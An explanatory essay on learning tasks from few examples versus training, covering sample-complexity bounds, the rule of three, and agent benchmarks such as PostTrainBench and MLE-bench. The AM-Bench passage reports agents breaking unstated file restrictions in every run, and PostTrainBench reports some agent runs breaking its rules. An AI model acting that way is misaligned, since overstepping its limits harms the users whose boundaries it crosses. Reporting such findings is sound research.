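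Suppose a model spends a week at an accounting firm and learns that one partner wants to see every draft. When the next letter is ready, the model without the week's history gives a 95% probability to sending it to the client and 5% to sending it to the partner. With the history, the probabilities are reversed. The KL term for this decision is $0.9\ln 19\approx2.65$, while at "Dear Sir" it is close to zero because the history makes no difference there. Training therefore changes the model's behaviour mainly where the lesson applies, which should limit the damage to the rest of what it has learned. The model with the history in its prompt supplies the correction, so nobody has to write a verifier.

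But the student can learn only what the teacher picked up from its prompt. If an agent has worked from a wrong assumption about the database all week, distillation makes it permanent. According to Patel, another weakness is that once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt follows from it, so the teacher's corrections to the rest are of little use. In one proposed remedy, the teacher rewrites the attempt from the first error onwards. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that building a good self-teacher also takes resources.

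Patel also describes a more speculative method he calls dreaming, in which the model practises in simulations it has built of the user's work, much like the self-training he imagined in June 2025. His precedent is EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games. After two hours with a new game, it would probably beat a person who had practised for the same time. But it plays dozens of simulated games for every real step, so whether it is more sample-efficient than a person depends on whether those games count as experience. Patel says he considers the idea speculative because an accounting firm is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

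A model that dreamed successfully would be doing most of the model-training system's work. So training for particular tasks is unnecessary only if learning in the prompt becomes good enough without dreaming or distillation. Patel's forecast for the end of 2027 combines learning in the prompt with training. An agent works alongside someone for a week and gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and if the week went well, the base model absorbs its lessons.

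### Broad training on office work

The best recent evidence on broad training for office work comes from Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorkFactory*, published in October. They generated 112,686 practice tasks across 612 occupations, almost entirely with AI. For each task, the software

1. takes an idea from a list of occupations, a directory of skills or a real document, such as choosing a supplier of shipping cartons;
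2. works backwards from the finished product to the information it requires, here the sales forecasts, price quotations and discount rules;
3. finds or writes the files that contain this information;
4. has an agent attempt the task, and repairs whatever makes it impossible, for example by adding a freight charge that one supplier's quotation left out;
5. records a strong model, GLM-5.3, doing the task from start to finish.

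Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller models to imitate the recordings and tested the results, called WorkPilot, on GDPval-AA. This test has an AI judge compare two models' work on 220 professional tasks and converts the verdicts into a chess-style rating. Fine-tuning raised the rating of a model with 35 billion weights from 879 to 1565, while GLM-5.3 scored 1646. By the paper's fitted formula, the model would win about 1% of its comparisons with GLM-5.3 before fine-tuning and about 38% after. It also improved on three other tests of office work, including JobBench, where its score rose from 28.9 to 62.4.

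This one model covers 612 occupations with no further training by the user. The first 5,000 training tasks added 447 points, and the last 35,000 or so added 13. Those first 5,000 amount to only about eight tasks per occupation if they were spread evenly, so lessons from one task must have helped a good deal with others. Some of those lessons were probably about how to work rather than about any occupation. The original model stopped after about 25 steps on average, which rose to 163 after 2,000 training tasks and then fell to 86 with the full set.

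WorkPilot has not been tested on unfamiliar kinds of work. Zeng and colleagues checked that none of the test tasks was in the training set, but they report no experiment that left a whole field, such as law, out of training and then tested the model on it. About five-sixths of the recordings also used the same software tools as the GDPval-AA test, so WorkPilot was trained on the test's format as well as the work. It learned by copying a stronger model, and when Zeng and colleagues used a weaker teacher for 30,000 of the tasks, the student's rating was 235 points lower. These results show that a small model can cheaply acquire office skills that a larger one already has, but not that broad training creates the ability to learn new ones. WorkPilot also works only with text, so it cannot handle the biologist's slides.

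### Whether a user would notice

The biologist supplies her slides and gets back a count. She has no particular reason to care whether the software put her examples in a prompt or used them to train a model, and a well-designed product might choose between the two without telling her.

The difference would show up in her bills. A prompt has to carry the examples every time, whereas a trained model has already absorbed them. With $L$ tokens of examples, a price $p$ for reading each token and a training run that costs $F$, training is cheaper after

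$$n=\frac{F}{pL}$$

uses. At invented prices, 50,000 tokens of examples might cost 2.5 cents to read each time and a training run might cost $20, so training pays off after 800 uses. A bookkeeper gets through 800 bills quickly. The office manager with one late supplier never gets there, and would want an answer before a training run had finished.

Notes and prompts are easier to maintain than a model the firm has trained itself. A manager can read them, delete a mistaken line, and reuse them with next year's model. With its own trained copy, the firm has to repeat the training to switch to a better model, and it can't easily check what the copy has learned about a client.

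For some work, the choice between prompting and training still determines whether the result is any good. If Nesov is right that a model can't learn to play chess well just by adapting on the job, no prompt will be enough for skills of that depth. The low scores on Dou and colleagues' data-analysis tasks suggest that prompts were also a weak way to teach unfamiliar patterns, at least in early 2026. The ability to train a new model is therefore a poor test of generality but a useful fallback. A sensible version of the model-training system would try prompting first, and train only when that failed or when the task came up often enough to justify the cost.

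## How much a few examples can tell a learner

The biologist's examples contain the same information whether software puts them in a prompt or trains a model on them. Some limits on what anyone could learn from them therefore apply to both methods and to any future method.

### Why examples are not enough by themselves

Suppose the biologist describes each cell by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it is larger than its neighbours, whether its nucleus is kidney-shaped and whether it touches a blood vessel. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible combinations. A rule for spotting macrophages assigns yes or no to each combination, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules. If she labels five cells with different combinations, she fixes five of the answers and leaves the other 1,019 open, so $2^{1019}$ rules, a number with 307 digits, agree with all five labels.

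These rules also split evenly on every cell she has not labelled. For each rule that calls such a cell a macrophage, another calls it something different and gives the same answers for all other cells. So the five examples alone give no reason to prefer either answer, and only the learner's inductive bias can favour one.

The general result is called "no free lunch". *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes several versions. In the best-known one, every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right when averaged over all conceivable yes-or-no problems. By that measure, a careful scientist does no better than a coin flip, or than a contrarian who always bets that the pattern so far will break, because the pattern breaks in as many conceivable problems as it holds.

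*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) reports that people often use the theorem to argue that no general-purpose learning method exists and that researchers should concentrate on particular fields. If they were right, a system that handles any task would be impossible. Goldblum and colleagues reply that the theorem averages mostly over problems nobody has. Nearly all of the $2^{1024}$ rules are random lists of 1,024 answers that can't be described much more briefly than by writing them out. At most one in 512 has a description even ten bits shorter. People can usually state the rules they care about in a sentence or two.

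Neural networks also seem to favour simple rules. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, including records of airline delays, into images and trained networks designed for photographs on them. The images had no spatial structure for the networks to use, yet the group could prove that the networks would do well on new rows, because they had learned simple rules. GPT-3 also gave much higher probability to number sequences that a short formula could produce. Untrained language models with random weights favoured these sequences too.

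The theorem is therefore no obstacle if "any task" means any task a person would plausibly want done. But a preference for simple rules works less well for offices than for cells, because many office rules are arbitrary. An expenses policy might require a director's signature for meals above £40 unless the client is Norwegian. No sensible bias would make that exception likely in advance, so the examples have to include a Norwegian client, or someone has to state the exception.

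### Counting the examples

Learning theory can say how many examples are enough. Suppose a learner considers a finite set $H$ of candidate rules and chooses one that fits all $m$ examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that rule is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new cases if

$$m\ge\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $|H|$ is the number of candidates. University of Illinois' *Lecture 24* (2025) gives a short proof. Call a rule bad if its error rate is above $\varepsilon$. A bad rule fits one random example with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, and all $m$ with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Since there are at most $|H|$ bad rules, the chance that any of them fits everything is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the bound.

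The table uses $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, which means the user wants to be 95% sure that the rule is right at least 95% of the time.

| What the learner still thinks possible | Candidate rules | Examples needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule on ten yes-or-no features | $2^{1024}$ | 14,256 |
| Any rule that twenty yes-or-no choices describe | $2^{20}$ | 337 |
| Each of ten features must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter | $3^{10}$ | 280 |
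| A shortlist of eight rules | 8 | 102 |
| A single rule | 1 | 60 |

The family with $3^{10}$ rules is a standard textbook case, which the University of Wisconsin uses in its lecture slides. Doubling the number of candidate rules adds only about 14 to the number of examples needed, so a learner can consider a million rules. It can't consider every possible rule, because with no bias it would need 14,256 examples, and only 1,024 different cells are possible.

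At this standard, a hundred examples, the usual upper limit for few-shot learning, are enough to choose among at most seven candidate rules. A learner that can guarantee 95% accuracy from so few examples must have worked out most of the task before seeing them.

These are worst-case figures, which have to hold for the trickiest rule and the least helpful examples, and they can be much higher than necessary. Li, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, studied how to reconstruct a long stretch of DNA from short random fragments. By measuring more exactly how little information the result contains, they cut the number of fragments their bound required by a factor of about seven, with the same reconstruction method. In the best case, each well-chosen example rules out half of the remaining candidates, so 20 examples could single out one rule among $2^{20}$. But Li and colleagues also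 quote a result that, for most sets of rules, no learner can give the guarantee in the worst case with fewer than about $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ examples, which is 60 here.

In one respect the formula is too optimistic. It assumes that some candidate fits every example, but two pathologists may disagree about a cell, and two accountants about a lunch. If no rule fits perfectly, the Illinois notes give a requirement of

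$$m\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

for the error rate on the examples to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. For $2^{20}$ rules, that raises the figure from 337 to about 3,510. Much professional judgement belongs in this category.

### Learning a bias from earlier tasks

Researchers used to narrow down the candidate rules by hand, for example by deciding which features of a cell mattered. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, analysed how a learner could do this itself. The learner practises on many tasks from one "environment", such as recognising the faces of different people. It looks for a set of rules that contains a good rule for each practice task, then considers only that set when learning to recognise a new person's face.

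For one kind of neural network, Baxter proved that the number of examples needed for each task grows no faster than

$$a+\frac{b}{n}$$

up to a constant factor. Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $a$ is the number of examples a learner would need if it already had the right bias, and $b$ measures how hard the bias is to find. Take invented values of 20 for $a$ and 10,000 for $b$. A learner with a single task needs about 10,020 examples, but with a hundred tasks it needs about 120 for each, and with ten thousand tasks about 21. The cost of finding the bias almost disappears, while the 20 examples remain. Baxter also describes an experiment with Japanese characters, in which a program learned from 400 characters how to judge whether two images were alike, and then used that judgement to learn 2,600 characters it had never met.

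Pretraining gives a language model a bias in the form of probabilities over rules instead of a shortlist. Goldblum and colleagues use a version of the bound that replaces $\ln|H|$ with $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}$, where $P(h)$ is the probability the learner gave to rule $h$ before seeing any examples. The same replacement works in the formula behind the table. If the right rule starts with a probability of one in eight, 102 examples are enough, however many other rules the learner considers. If it starts at one in a million, about 336 are enough. The ordinary expenses policy might start with the first probability and the Norwegian exception with the second.

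Baxter's guarantee has two limits that matter for a system meant to handle any task. New tasks must come from the same environment as the practice tasks, and the guarantee covers only the average task, so the system can still do badly on some. If the best rule in the learned set is wrong 2% of the time, averaged over tasks, it could still be wrong 20% of the time on as many as one task in ten. A user with an unusual task has no easy way to know whether it is one of those.

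### Examples that fit two tasks

A learner with an excellent bias can still choose the wrong task when the examples fit two tasks that a person might sensibly want. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) uses English words paired with Japanese translations that are also correct in Chinese, such as "university" and 大学. Even a learner that knows both languages perfectly can't tell from these pairs which one the user wants. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), the task was to name a product's maker, but some prompts included pairs such as "Hwasong-6: North Korea", where the answer is both the missile's maker and its country. Those prompts weakened the internal signals for naming makers and activated the ones for naming countries.

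*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) compared people with models on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Each sentence had two features that could decide its label, such as the human and the indoor place in "The researcher is in the museum". After two labelled sentences and no useful instructions, people and many of the models scored about 50%, except that people got every answer right on a task about negation, presumably because the word "not" stands out to them. Once the instructions named the feature, people scored perfectly on all but one of the six tasks.

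Tamkin and colleagues also tried giving up to 20 examples. The best model, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, beat the human participants, but every model did much worse than an ideal learner would. Older models improved greatly on unfamiliar ambiguous tasks after fine-tuning on a small set of ambiguous examples. All of these models are now very old, and the sentences were simple by design, but the finding suggests that handling ambiguity is partly a skill that training can improve.

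How fast examples clear up an ambiguity depends on which ones they are. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, prove that, for a task the model met in pretraining, the error with $N$ examples eventually falls to at most

$$\beta e^{-\alpha N}+\varepsilon_M$$

where $\varepsilon_M$ is an error that comes from the model's own imperfections, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ depends on the rival task that is hardest to tell apart from the right one. Suppose the biologist wants every macrophage, but a detector that finds only those in inflamed skin would agree with her on 49 cells out of 50. The chance that $N$ random cells include none that separates the two tasks is $0.98^N$, or about $e^{-0.02N}$. After 100 labelled cells it is still 13%. If she had deliberately included one macrophage from healthy skin, one cell would have been enough.

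Their theory also implies that consistent labels help even when they make no sense to an outsider. If a company calls an operation "Atlas" in every example, the misleading name does a fixed amount of harm, which enough examples can outweigh. If each example uses a different odd name, the harm can grow as fast as the evidence.

### Asking the user

Asking the biologist one question, "only the inflamed skin, or all of it?", could replace a hundred labelled cells. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) divides clarification into deciding when to ask, choosing what to ask and using the answer properly. But *Asking What Matters* (2026), which examined 700 vaguely specified software tasks, notes that extra questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, partly because the answers add irrelevant material to the prompt.

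Current agents tend not to ask for clarification when their instructions are incomplete. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks with full instructions and wrote six versions of each that left something vague or missing. They ran five models, though not GPT-6 Astra, in four harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent). The agents succeeded 76.5% of the time with full instructions, 25.0% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with a missing goal. In three of the four harnesses, they asked for clarification in only about one run in ten.

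Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions. They estimated how much answers would have helped by giving each run that asked a question the success rate of the same system with full instructions. When the goal was missing, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. Missing restrictions caused more trouble. When nobody mentioned that some files were off limits, for example, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks but broke a restriction every time. Answers would have raised success only from zero to 3.2%, because the agents hardly ever asked.

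People often hand over work without stating every rule, and a new assistant would usually guess that the salary files are private, so failing an agent for breaking an unstated rule is only a little unfair. The model-training system would have the same trouble, because examples show what to do and rarely what to avoid. Twenty finished supplier reports don't show that their author avoided phoning the supplier's other customers.

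### Checking that the model has learned the task

Suppose the system has trained a detector and the biologist tries it on ten new slides. It makes no mistakes. If it would fail on a share $p$ of all such slides, the chance of a perfect run on $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect run therefore satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

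when $n$ is above about 30. This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. After ten perfect slides the exact limit is 26%, so the detector could still be failing on a quarter of slides. It takes 60 slides without a failure to bring the limit down to 5%, and 300 to reach 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no complications at all from keyhole operations.

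The 60 slides match the 60 examples for a single candidate rule in the earlier table because a finished detector is one rule. That makes $\ln|H|$ zero and leaves only $\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$, which is about 3 when $\delta$ is 0.05. The bound thus has one term for finding the rule and another for checking it, and a better bias can reduce only the first, almost to zero. A system could learn a task correctly from five examples and still have no way to demonstrate this to the person who supplied them.

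The biologist can't avoid this by testing on her training slides, because the detector may have memorised them. If she keeps five of her twenty slides for testing and the detector gets all five right, the limit is 45%.

Trying many models makes the check harder. Goldblum and colleagues argue that software can compare a large number of models on held-out data with little risk of being misled, and this is true with thousands of labelled cases. But suppose a system trains 1,000 candidates and keeps one that makes no mistakes on the test cases. That candidate may be a poor one that got lucky, and ruling this out to the same standard takes about 198 test cases instead of 60. With twenty slides, the best score among 1,000 designs would mostly reflect luck.

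Employers trust a new accountant because of her qualifications and their experience of other accountants, without first watching her complete 300 tax returns. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that statisticians should use such information as well, instead of acting as if ten clean trials were all they knew. Suppose 90% of the detectors the system has built for similar jobs fail on 2% of slides, and the other 10% fail on 30%. After ten perfect slides, the chance that this detector is one of the bad ones drops from 10% to about 0.4%. So a track record can replace much of the testing if the new job really is similar to the earlier ones.

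### Slides from another laboratory

A hospital now sends the biologist skin samples that it stained by a different method. The bound and the rule of three both assume that new cases come from the same source as the examples, which lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) state as a condition of the theory. The new samples do not meet this condition.

In her own slides, macrophages may have been both foamier and slightly paler than their neighbours. A rule about texture and a rule about colour would then both fit every cell she labelled, and would give different answers only on the hospital's slides. Tamkin and colleagues treat this as another form of task ambiguity, as when a model learns to recognise a photographer's watermark instead of the object in the picture.

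Her twenty slides might hold 4,000 labelled cells, many more than 337. But all of them came from one laboratory, so they count as a single example for learning what a change of stain does. Another thousand cells from her own microscope would not help with this, and artificial examples would help only if the software varied the stain realistically.

A better bias could help a great deal. Slides from many laboratories would include many stains, so a system that had practised on them would have learned to rely more on texture than on colour. In Baxter's terms, the hospital's slides would then belong to the environment the system had practised in, though slides with a newly invented stain might not.

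The system could also have asked her at the start whether she wanted a detector for her own slides or for anybody's. Her examples fit either request, and from her answer the system would have known to collect slides from elsewhere before training.

The biologist's test results don't apply to the hospital's slides. If the detector had got all 300 of her own slides right, the 1% limit on its failure rate would apply only to her laboratory. There are no test results for the hospital's stain, so the failure rate there could be anything up to 100%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, recommends the same caution with patients, because the rule of three gives each age group or sex its own limit, based on the number of people from that group in the trial. If the detector got ten out of ten hospital slides right, the limit for the hospital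 would fall to 26%. To be 95% sure that the detector works in at least 95% of laboratories, the biologist would need good results from about 60 laboratories, however many slides each one sent.

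## How well AI agents train models today

The biologist's twenty slides leave much of the task unspecified, so a system that trains a detector on them has to get the missing information elsewhere. Engineers have several ways to supply it, and AI agents can use most of them without help. But the best-known tests of these agents give them far more to work with than a few examples.

### Ways to train from a few examples

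The most common method is to generate synthetic data. Suppose a bookkeeper has coded twenty restaurant bills by hand. A large language model uses them as examples to write several thousand more, each with the account it belongs to. Software removes duplicates and obvious mistakes, and engineers fine-tune a smaller model on the rest. Zeng and colleagues trained WorkPilot for office work on a much larger set of AI-generated tasks.

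Besides the examples, this method needs a strong model that can already partly do the task and some way of catching the model's mistakes. It adds no information about the firm. If none of the twenty bills involves a Norwegian client, several thousand imitations won't reveal any special rule the firm has for such clients.

AI agents can train models very well for widely known tasks. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents train small language models to do well on standard tests. The models trained by an agent using GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, averaged 7.5%, the same as untrained ones. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from Alibaba and several Beijing universities, reports that the average rose to 33.4% when the agent used GLM-4.7 with ANDES, a tool that generates training examples on request and reports back on them. Other differences in the software around the model may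 explain part of the gain.

Sakana AI's networks skip the training run by producing an adapter directly. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the adapter changes it to

$$W'=W+BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. With $d=4{,}096$ and $r=8$, $A$ and $B$ hold 65,536 numbers between them, while $W$ holds 16.8 million.

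A network that produces adapters must first be trained. Sakana AI's 2025 version, which produces an adapter from a written description of a task, was trained on nearly 500 tasks. In Baxter's terms those tasks are its environment, and there is no guarantee that it will do well on a task unlike them. It also produces adapters for only one base model, so anyone who switches to a better model has to train the network again.

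Reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't require worked answers, but it does require a grader. The model attempts each of a small set of prompts several times, the grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. In a common version called GRPO, the push that attempt $i$ receives is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its score, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of all the scores for that prompt. If two attempts out of eight are right, each of these gets a push of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every push is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has only about an 8% chance of getting even one right in eight, so the method suits tasks the model can already do some of the time.

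Training can work with very few prompts. In 2025 a group that included researchers from the University of Washington and Microsoft trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights on a single problem, and its score on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Other researchers soon found that related models improved a good deal even when the scores used to train them were random. The training probably brought out skills that the model had already picked up from a great deal of mathematical text.

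For tables of data, such as a list of customers with a column showing who paid late, some models need no further training. TabPFN, the best known, was trained on millions of invented tables, each with its own hidden rule linking the columns. A user gives it the labelled rows and the new ones together, and it fills in the missing column. This is in-context learning applied to table rows instead of text. Frank Hutter's group at the University of Freiburg published a new version in *Nature* in January 2025. On classification tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest rival methods did after four hours of tuning. It still needs columns that are relevant to the answer and new rows that resemble the old ones.

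For the biologist, a system would more likely fine-tune a pretrained image model on her cells, and on any labelled cells it could find in public collections, than use any of these. Choosing the method is part of the work, so tests are more informative when they let the agent choose.

### PostTrainBench

Rank and colleagues studied whether agents could do post-training, the work that turns a raw pretrained language model into a useful one. They used four small base models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights (SmolLM3, Gemma 3 and two sizes of Qwen3) and paired each with seven tests. The tests cover school mathematics, competition mathematics, short programs, graduate-level science, creative writing, conversations about health, and function calling. In function calling, a model reads a request and the description of a software function, then has to write the exact command that would carry out the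 request.

For each of the 28 pairings, an agent received the base model, one powerful graphics processor (an Nvidia H100), internet access and ten hours. It received no starter code, training data or suggested settings, and nobody answered its questions. The agent could choose its data and method, but it had to start from the model provided and could not train on the test questions. Some runs broke the rules, and Rank and colleagues scored these as if the agent had left the model untrained.

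In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma 3 to write short Python programs. It tried the untrained model on 20 problems and got none right. It then found a public collection of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove any that resembled the test, and started training on 203,178 examples. The training run timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a run, worked out that a missing configuration file was stopping the scoring program, and got 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, it started one more training run, and the resulting model scored 37.3%. The job took nine hours and twenty minutes, and the agent's model fees came to $4.62. An experienced engineer would probably have estimated the length of the first training run before starting it, but would find the rest of the process familiar.

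The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% over the seven tests. Untrained models averaged 7.5%, and versions tuned by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. Agents had improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, averaged 9.9%.

Rank and colleagues also gave the untrained models a few worked examples in the prompt, which brought their average to 18.1%. Sixteen of the 22 agent entries scored lower than this. For most of the agents, then, ten hours of training helped less than putting some examples in a prompt, as people who think task-by-task training is unnecessary would predict. The main exception was function calling, where examples in the prompt left the average at 1.7%, while Opus 4.6 trained the models to 75.9%.

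Agents also beat the developers on function calling. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 to 89%, while Google's own tuned version scored 67%. An agent got SmolLM3 to 91%, while its developer, Hugging Face, had reached 84%. These are impressive results for an agent with ten hours, since developers spend thousands of processor hours on tuning. But Google was tuning Gemma to chat, reason, write code and handle many languages safely, while the agent could ignore those goals. This is a clear case of narrow automation, and Rank and colleagues point out that the result doesn't mean agents can repeat the full process that produces a versatile assistant.

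### Reading the score

The averages are easy to misread because they give the tests unequal weights. Each test counts in inverse proportion to the distance between the untrained models and the developers' versions, so competition mathematics, where tuning helps least, counts three times as much as function calling. This has a convenient consequence. If $u_i$, $a_i$ and $d_i$ are the scores on test $i$ of the untrained models, the agent's models and the developers' models, and $U$, $A$ and $D$ are the three weighted averages, then

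$$\frac{A-U}{D-U}=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\frac{a_i-u_i}{d_i-u_i}$$

The share of the overall gap that an agent closes is the average of the shares it closes on the seven tests, which is 36% for Opus 4.6.

More than half of that came from two tests. The agent closed 89% of the gap on function calling and 61% on graduate-level science. The science questions are multiple choice with four options, so a model that guesses gets 25%. The models Opus 4.6 trained got 25.5%. The untrained models scored only 8.5% because they often failed to give an answer in a form the scoring program could read. Teaching a model to guess in the right format would therefore close 60% of the gap without teaching it any science. On the benchmark as a whole, Rank and colleagues expected agents to get from 7.5% to around 30% fairly easily, just by training models to follow instructions and format their answers, and thought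 that getting towards 50% would require harder methods.

Agents have since moved well into that range. The ICML 2026 abstract of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. By November, the official results, as reproduced in *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), showed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 41.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's Codex software, at 36.2%. *TrainExplorer* reached 39.0% with a weaker model, GLM-5.2. Its comparison omits Fable 5, so its claim to beat every general-purpose agent holds only for the agents it lists.

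| Models | Average | Function calling | School maths | Graduate science | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Untrained, with examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 1.7 | 45.0 | 22.6 | 5.1 |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 23.2 | 75.9 | 41.0 | 25.5 | 5.0 |
| Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 94.4 | 69.5 | 30.1 | 7.5 |
| Trained by *TrainExplorer* | 39.0 | 92.0 | 78.5 | 31.8 | 11.4 |
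| Trained by Claude Fable 5 | 41.8 | 73.0 | 83.5 | 28.4 | 13.3 |
| Tuned by their developers | 51.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 36.2 | 29.2 |

Fable 5 closes 79% of the gap. It closes between 72% and 95% on six of the seven tests, but only 42% on competition mathematics. These results don't include GPT-6 Astra or any other model from the autumn, so the current figure is probably higher.

Epoch AI, which charts the leaderboard, interprets the average as a measure of "broad post-training competence". That is a fair description of the agent, but each of the 28 models behind an average is built for one test. The benchmark doesn't check whether the model that does school mathematics can still hold a conversation. As with the model-training system, a fairly general producer makes narrow models.

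### What a better procedure adds

*TrainExplorer* shows how much the agent software matters because it holds the language model fixed. Given ten hours in each, GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% in Claude Code and 39.0% in the *TrainExplorer* software. The difference comes from two practices that the *TrainExplorer* software enforces.

1. Before training anything, a planning agent consults a library of more than 300 papers on post-training and draws up a list of data sources and methods that suit the task.
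2. An agent picks one idea from the list and changes one part of the pipeline, such as the source of the data, while everything else stays as it was.
3. A second agent writes the code, and the software trains and scores the model.
4. A third agent compares the result with the previous one, question by question, and records what the change did. Then the cycle starts again.

On their own, agents tend to choose a method immediately and then adjust the details. Nearly all the agents that Rank and colleagues studied used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies right answers, and spent their remaining time on the data and settings. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage and mostly where a program could check the answers. In *TrainExplorer*'s comparison, Claude Code with GLM-5.2 changed its method or data source from one training run to the next 9.5%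 of the time, compared with 37.5% for the new software.

Both habits seem to help. On the smallest base model, the full system scored 37.8%, compared with 32.5% without the planning stage and 34.2% without the rule of changing one part at a time. But the planning stage depends on a library of published papers, which, according to the system's own paper, may offer little guidance in new or specialised fields. Many papers cover teaching language models mathematics, for example, but hardly any cover assigning accounting codes to one particular firm's expenses.

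Chen and colleagues, from Google and Johns Hopkins University, found something similar with Pro² Agent, which keeps a written list of what is holding a model back. Against each problem the agent notes possible remedies, each with a confidence $b$ between 0 and 1 that it raises or lowers after every experiment. It tries next whichever remedy has the highest value of

$$\frac{b}{N+1}$$

where $N$ is the number of times it has already worked on that problem. A remedy with confidence 0.8 for a problem it has tackled three times scores 0.2, so a remedy with confidence 0.3 for an untouched problem goes first. On PostTrainBench this agent averaged 30.7% using two of Google's cheaper or older models, while the stronger of the two managed 22.0% in an ordinary coding tool. It had 24 hours instead of ten, on a slower processor, so the comparison is rough.

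### The scoring program and the public data

PostTrainBench is far from a test of learning a task from a few examples, because it doesn't give the agents any examples. They get the name of a well-known test and a program that scores any model on it, which they can run as often as they like. They may read the test questions but not train on them. They also have internet access, and large amounts of similar material are available online for all seven tests. Claude found its 203,178 programming exercises with one search.

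In the biologist's terms, the agent has a machine that counts macrophages perfectly on the slides used to grade it, plus plenty of labelled macrophages. She can offer neither, and she wouldn't need a detector if a machine could already count her macrophages.

Unlimited scoring also inflates the results a little. *TrainExplorer* keeps whichever of its models scores highest on the test and reports that model's score. The 2025 competition mathematics test has only 30 problems. Suppose an agent trains ten models that can each solve 10% of such problems. On average, the luckiest of the ten will score about 19% on the test. *TrainExplorer* scores its chosen model three more times, which removes some of the luck, but always on the same 30 problems. This matters little for the overall result, which covers seven tests and shows gains of 30 points. It would matter a great deal for someone with only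 twenty slides, because a test that small measures accuracy imprecisely, as the rule of three shows.

A test closer to the question would withhold both advantages. The organisers would invent a task with no public data and give the agent twenty examples and a one-sentence explanation. The agent would have to decide how to tell a good model from a bad one, and the organisers would score the result once, on several hundred hidden cases. They should also give the same twenty examples to a person and, in a prompt, to a strong model. If the trained model did not beat the prompted one, the training would have been pointless. The comparison with the person would show how far each model was from being good enough to take over the task.

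Neither PostTrainBench nor MLE-bench, the other main benchmark, does this. MLE-bench withholds the scores but supplies plenty of data.

### Kaggle competitions

The 75 competitions in MLE-bench come from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for someone else's problem. The agent can't see the answers used to score it, so it has to hold back some of the labelled data to test its own models, which is closer to what a working data scientist faces.

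The benchmark awards medals by comparing the agent's score with the human leaderboard. *MLE-World* (2026) gives Kaggle's rules for gold. In a competition with fewer than 100 teams, the top 10% win gold, and with 100 to 249 teams, the top ten do. In larger competitions, gold goes to the top ten plus 0.2% of the number of teams, so with 1,000 teams the top twelve win it. Silver and bronze have lower thresholds.

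Agents have improved very quickly here too. Chen and colleagues' list of published results on all 75 competitions starts with a system built on DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, which won medals in 29.3% of them. Their own agent won medals in 70.7% within the standard 24 hours, equal to the best earlier result, and beat the median human team in 84%. Given 48 hours, it won medals in 76.0%. They take the increase as evidence that the agent keeps winning more medals when it has more time. That may be true, but they ran each version once, and the difference is four competitions.

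One of the four competitions described in detail is very close to the biologist's work. Entrants had to decide whether a small image of lymph node tissue contained cancer, and the organisers supplied more than 200,000 labelled images. The first idea that Pro² Agent tested, after 1.7 hours, scored far above the gold threshold. With that much labelled data, an agent can build a first-rate classifier for pathology images in less time than it takes to label a few slides carefully.

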